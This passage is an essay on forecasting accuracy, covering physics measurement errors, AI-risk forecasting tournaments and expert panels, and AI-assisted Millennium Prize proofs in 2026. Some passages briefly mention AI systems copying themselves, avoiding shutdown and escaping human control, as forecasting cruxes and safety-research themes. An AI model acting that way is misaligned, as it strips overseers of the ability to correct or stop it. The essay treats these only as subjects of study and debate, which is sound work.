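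Isaac adds that Birge made the 1935 result look more certain than it was by basing its uncertainty of 6 km/s only on the observations he thought were good. All the observations together give an uncertainty of about 13 km/s, which would put the modern value less than one and a half standard deviations from the 1935 result.

Physicists have made similar mistakes with other quantities. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 2002; first published 1986) reports that Robert Millikan's 1912 value for the charge of the electron was wrong by three standard deviations because he had relied on a faulty figure for the viscosity of air. Six measurements of a quantity in particle physics made before 1973 agreed reasonably well, but later, more accurate ones differed from the average of those six by about seven standard deviations. The experimental procedures did not explain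 the gap.

Understated uncertainties are not enough to show that scientists influenced one another. *Underestimation of Hubble constant error bars* (2024) examines 163 measurements of how fast the universe is expanding, made between 1976 and 2019. The results varied so much that the typical stated uncertainty would have had to be almost twice as large to account for the spread. These astronomers were overconfident, but their results disagreed too much, unlike early measurements of the speed of light, which agreed too closely.

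*Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) found that laboratories were overconfident about their accuracy even when outside influence was very unlikely. Its data, 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, included exercises in which several laboratories tested the same thing without knowing the expected value or each other's results. In 12 per cent of comparisons, two laboratories differed by more than five times their combined uncertainty. If they had judged their errors correctly, and the errors had followed the usual bell curve, this would have happened less than once in a million comparisons.

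Bailey found evidence of a bandwagon effect in physics, where measurements published at about the same time were more likely to agree than those published further apart. Medical measurements did not show this pattern. Physicists may have adjusted their work towards the expected answer, or those working in the same period may have used the same flawed techniques.

The laboratories that worked blind also had large disagreements far more often than particle physicists, whose results differed by more than five times the combined uncertainty in only 2.4 per cent of comparisons. This could be because physicists check surprising results more carefully than expected ones before publishing them. But the laboratories measured very different things, from genetic contamination in food to standard weights, some of which may be harder to measure.

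## Forecasts of AI by communities that read different things

Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction by 2100 in time to use it, so people who want to know how dangerous artificial intelligence is must decide which forecasters to trust. Specialists in such risks have been far more worried about AI than people with a record of accurate forecasts. The two groups tend to read different things and know different people, which might explain some of the disagreement.

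### A tournament on human extinction

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were superforecasters or experts, many of them specialists in a threat such as AI, nuclear weapons or pandemics. They made forecasts, explained their reasoning to one another in writing and could earn money by persuading others.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 per cent chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9 per cent and 1 per cent. The groups differed most, in percentage points, on AI, which the median superforecaster gave a 0.38 per cent chance of causing extinction.

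Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear threats. Knowledge of AI wouldn't explain a higher estimate for nuclear war, so part of the gap probably reflects a general view of how dangerous the world is.

Selection may also explain part of the difference, because the experts were not a representative sample of AI researchers. About 42 per cent of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many people in it worry about AI. The experts also dropped out at a higher rate, 51 per cent compared with 19 per cent, so those who stayed may have been unusually committed to the subject.

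Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Some later blamed the format. One often waited more than a week for feedback, had forgotten the details by then, and never got to know the dozen or so teammates, most of whom were anonymous. Another wanted video calls, and a third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. Earlier forecasting teams also had an easier subject to discuss, since they were predicting events a few months away and could share news about them.

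The participants may also have shared an error caused by the question format. In a separate survey, members of the public who answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, estimated extinction risks about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. Experts and superforecasters are probably less sensitive to the format, but the institute had not tested this.

### How the short-run forecasts turned out

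Before anyone could score the tournament, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gave three reasons to prefer the superforecasters' estimates. People with lower estimates of risk had been better at predicting what other participants would say, and people with high estimates showed signs of a pessimistic bias. The third reason was a little evidence on track records. In a survey about the effects of economic development programmes two to nine years later, superforecasters' best guesses were about as accurate as those of academics who studied the subject, and they were better than the academics at judging the range of likely results.

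The first reason is weak, because someone can predict colleagues' opinions well without knowing whether those opinions are right. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* acknowledges that the third reason concerns something very different from forecasting the next century.

By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of them concerned how well AI would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

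| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters did so by more. Each result favours the experts' forecasts by the ratio of the probabilities the two groups gave it, which ranges from about 2.2 for QuALITY to 3.7 for the Olympiad. All four results came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Multiplying the ratios, which gives about 65 to 1, would be valid only if the results were independent.

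The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Specialists may simply be optimistic about how fast their own technology will improve, though two fields are not much evidence.

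The groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. The best and worst differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

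The way superforecasters were selected may help to explain their errors on AI. Earlier tournaments had selected them for accuracy on questions that mostly resolved within a couple of years. If assuming little change is usually right on such questions, the selection will favour people who make that assumption, and they will tend to be wrong together when something changes quickly.

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. If the scores followed a bell curve, it would have beaten about 84 per cent of participants. There was weak evidence that it also beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend.

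Accuracy on the 38 short-run questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of any of the long-run risks. Luck has a large effect on scores from so few questions and would hide a modest correlation. Still, the scores give little reason to prefer either group's forecasts for 2100, which weakens the 2023 argument for trusting the superforecasters.

The next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9 per cent chance, and superforecasters gave it 1 per cent.

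### What sceptics and worriers disagree about

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and more discussion, for a project called *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned that it would. The concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by people in effective altruism and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

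For eight weeks, the participants read background material, wrote to one another and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds, and preferred ones that would resolve by 2030.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (at the start) | 0.10% | 25% |
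| The same question (at the end) | 0.12% | 20% |
| By 2100, AI outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive tasks | 90% | 88% |
| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | Year 2450 | Year 2045 |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The two sides barely converged, and many of the people who changed their forecasts said that the arguments were not the reason. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments does not seem to explain the lasting disagreement. The two sides also largely agreed on whether powerful AI would arrive this century.

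Different expectations for the next few years explained little of the gap. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. Sceptics said such a demonstration would change their views more than theory had. Concerned participants said they would worry less if years of progress went by without one. But the institute expected one of the top cruxes to close only about 5 per cent of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points.

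The larger disagreements were about four longer-term questions: how soon AI will far exceed human abilities, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. Suppose a catastrophe requires all four to go badly. Someone who gives each a 67 per cent chance of going badly, given that the others do, would put the overall risk at about 20 per cent, while someone who gives each a chance of just under 19 per cent would put it at 0.12 per cent. If the second person came to fully agree with the first on one of the four, her estimate would more than triple, but only to about 0.4 per cent.

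In making these judgements, the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the observation that many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived, and they gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments.

Readers of the institute's announcement disagreed about how to interpret this. One suggested that people who predict something unprecedented have to rely on theory because there are no historical examples. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, so this one's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that it is wrong too. The reply has some force, but it is weaker now because the superforecasters gave such low odds to AI results that then occurred.

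Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds. But if everyone on one side waits for a few respected colleagues to change their minds first, the whole side may keep its view.

### Whether reading changes views

Severin Field's 2025 survey of AI experts found that those least concerned about catastrophic risks were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. One such idea is instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding shutdown.

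People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about the subject, so a higher rate of worry among readers does not show that reading more would make the unconcerned worry more. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 researchers are worried, and that 60 per cent of these read the safety literature, compared with 15 per cent of the rest. The readers will then be 120 worried people and 120 others, so half of them will be worried, compared with about 11 per cent of the non-readers, even if reading has never changed anyone's mind.

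The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration read the material and understood the arguments, but their median estimate rose only from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. However, the institute had chosen them because they disagreed strongly with the other side, so the group probably lacked people who are easily persuaded. An AI researcher who has never heard the arguments might react differently. A better test of whether reading raises concern would assign safety papers to randomly chosen researchers and compare their views with those of colleagues who had read something else.

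Researchers who worry about AI are also divided. AI safety researchers mostly study how future systems might escape human control, while AI ethics researchers mostly study present harms, such as biased decisions about loans or jobs. In a 2025 analysis of co-authorship, Roytburg and Miller found that researchers mostly wrote papers with others in their own field, and that a small share of papers accounted for most of the links between the two fields.

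In the simulations of divided organisations, separate groups did well when they had a few links between them, but all the members were working on one problem. Safety and ethics researchers often ask different questions, so their separation may be an ordinary division of labour. Co-authorship also doesn't show what people read, since a researcher may read another field's papers closely without writing any with its members.

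### The Millennium Prize forecast

A later panel drew its experts from a wider range of backgrounds and found smaller differences between groups. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy, along with superforecasters and members of the public. One question was about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one by 2025.

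The median expert gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of these problems by the end of 2027, rising to 20 per cent for 2030 and 60 per cent for 2040. Superforecasters, the public and every category of expert gave largely similar answers.

AI solved two of the problems within about a year. The first was the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids flow. OpenAI set some 10,000 AI agents to work on it in late August 2026, and within 88 hours they had proved that the equations sometimes break down, according to Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The second was the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17.4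 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

The panel's question may still resolve as "No" for 2027. It resolves as "Yes" only if the Clay Mathematics Institute credibly reports by the deadline that an AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify to substantial help from AI. In September the institute wrote in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) that the problem "has apparently been settled". In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) of 4 December, it called the Riemann announcement historic, but expected the proof to be arduous to understand and defended its own unhurried evaluation. Murphy and colleagues will have to decide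 whether statements like these are enough.

If the human contribution is in doubt, five specialists will vote on whether AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. Alpöge's proof would probably pass. It fills more than 250,000 pages, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, and Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion. The Navier-Stokes paper is also a joint effort. OpenAI is its named author but acknowledges the work of mathematicians alongside its models, as the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) points out.

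The prize has stricter conditions than the panel's question, which did not require anyone to win it. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, a solution must appear in an approved outlet, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept it. Many panellists with low forecasts still cited the two-year wait as a reason why 2027 was almost impossible. Someone who counted confirmation as part of the question, and who thought that AI had a 40 per cent chance of solving a problem by 2027 and the Clay institute a 25 per cent chance of confirming it in time, would also have answered 10 per cent. The panel's figure therefore probably understates how likely its members thought AI was to solve a problem by 2027.

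### What one surprise can show

A "Yes" resolution would not show that the panel was badly calibrated, since about one in ten of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance should happen. It would favour a rival who had said 50 per cent over the panel by 5 to 1, which is some evidence but far from decisive. The two proofs don't count as two failures, because either one would have settled the question.

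A fair test of calibration needs many forecasts, including forgotten ones where nothing surprising happened. If a panel gave 20 unrelated events a 10 per cent chance each, it should expect about two to occur. Six or more would occur by luck only about 1 per cent of the time, so that result would be good evidence of miscalibration. But questions about AI are seldom unrelated. One unexpected advance in reasoning could make half a dozen unlikely events happen together, just as it raised several test scores in the 2022 tournament.

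The panel provides better evidence that groups can share errors. If the median economist, computer scientist, superforecaster and member of the public all say about 10 per cent, their agreement is weaker confirmation than four independent estimates would be. They had all seen the same background information, including the fact that only one of the seven problems had been solved in 25 years, and they could all follow the same news about AI. A minister who balanced a committee by profession would have gained little variety of opinion on this question.

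Forecasts varied much more between individuals than between groups. A quarter of the experts gave 3 per cent or less for 2027, and a tenth gave about 45 per cent or more. Those with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems and would do so within about a year and a half. The problem turned out to be Navier-Stokes, which OpenAI solved about 20 months later. Most panellists with low forecasts either did not mention the statement or dismissed what companies say about themselves. Their distrust was reasonable, since AI companies profit from high expectations, but in this case it led them to discount useful evidence.

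One mathematician told Quanta Magazine that ten years earlier nobody had believed the Navier-Stokes equations could break down. Specialists' opinion began to shift in 2013, after two researchers found strong evidence that a simpler set of fluid equations could. The consensus on continental drift also changed in response to new evidence.

Choosing forecasters by their records would not have helped much with the Millennium question. Among members of the public whose accuracy Murphy and colleagues could measure from other studies, those with worse records tended to give AI slightly higher odds, though the link was weak. Informed people were still being surprised much later. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that on the evening before Alpöge's announcement, somebody at a dinner asked him whether an AI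 proof of the hypothesis was still several years away. By then, he writes, AI had already proved a weaker version of it.
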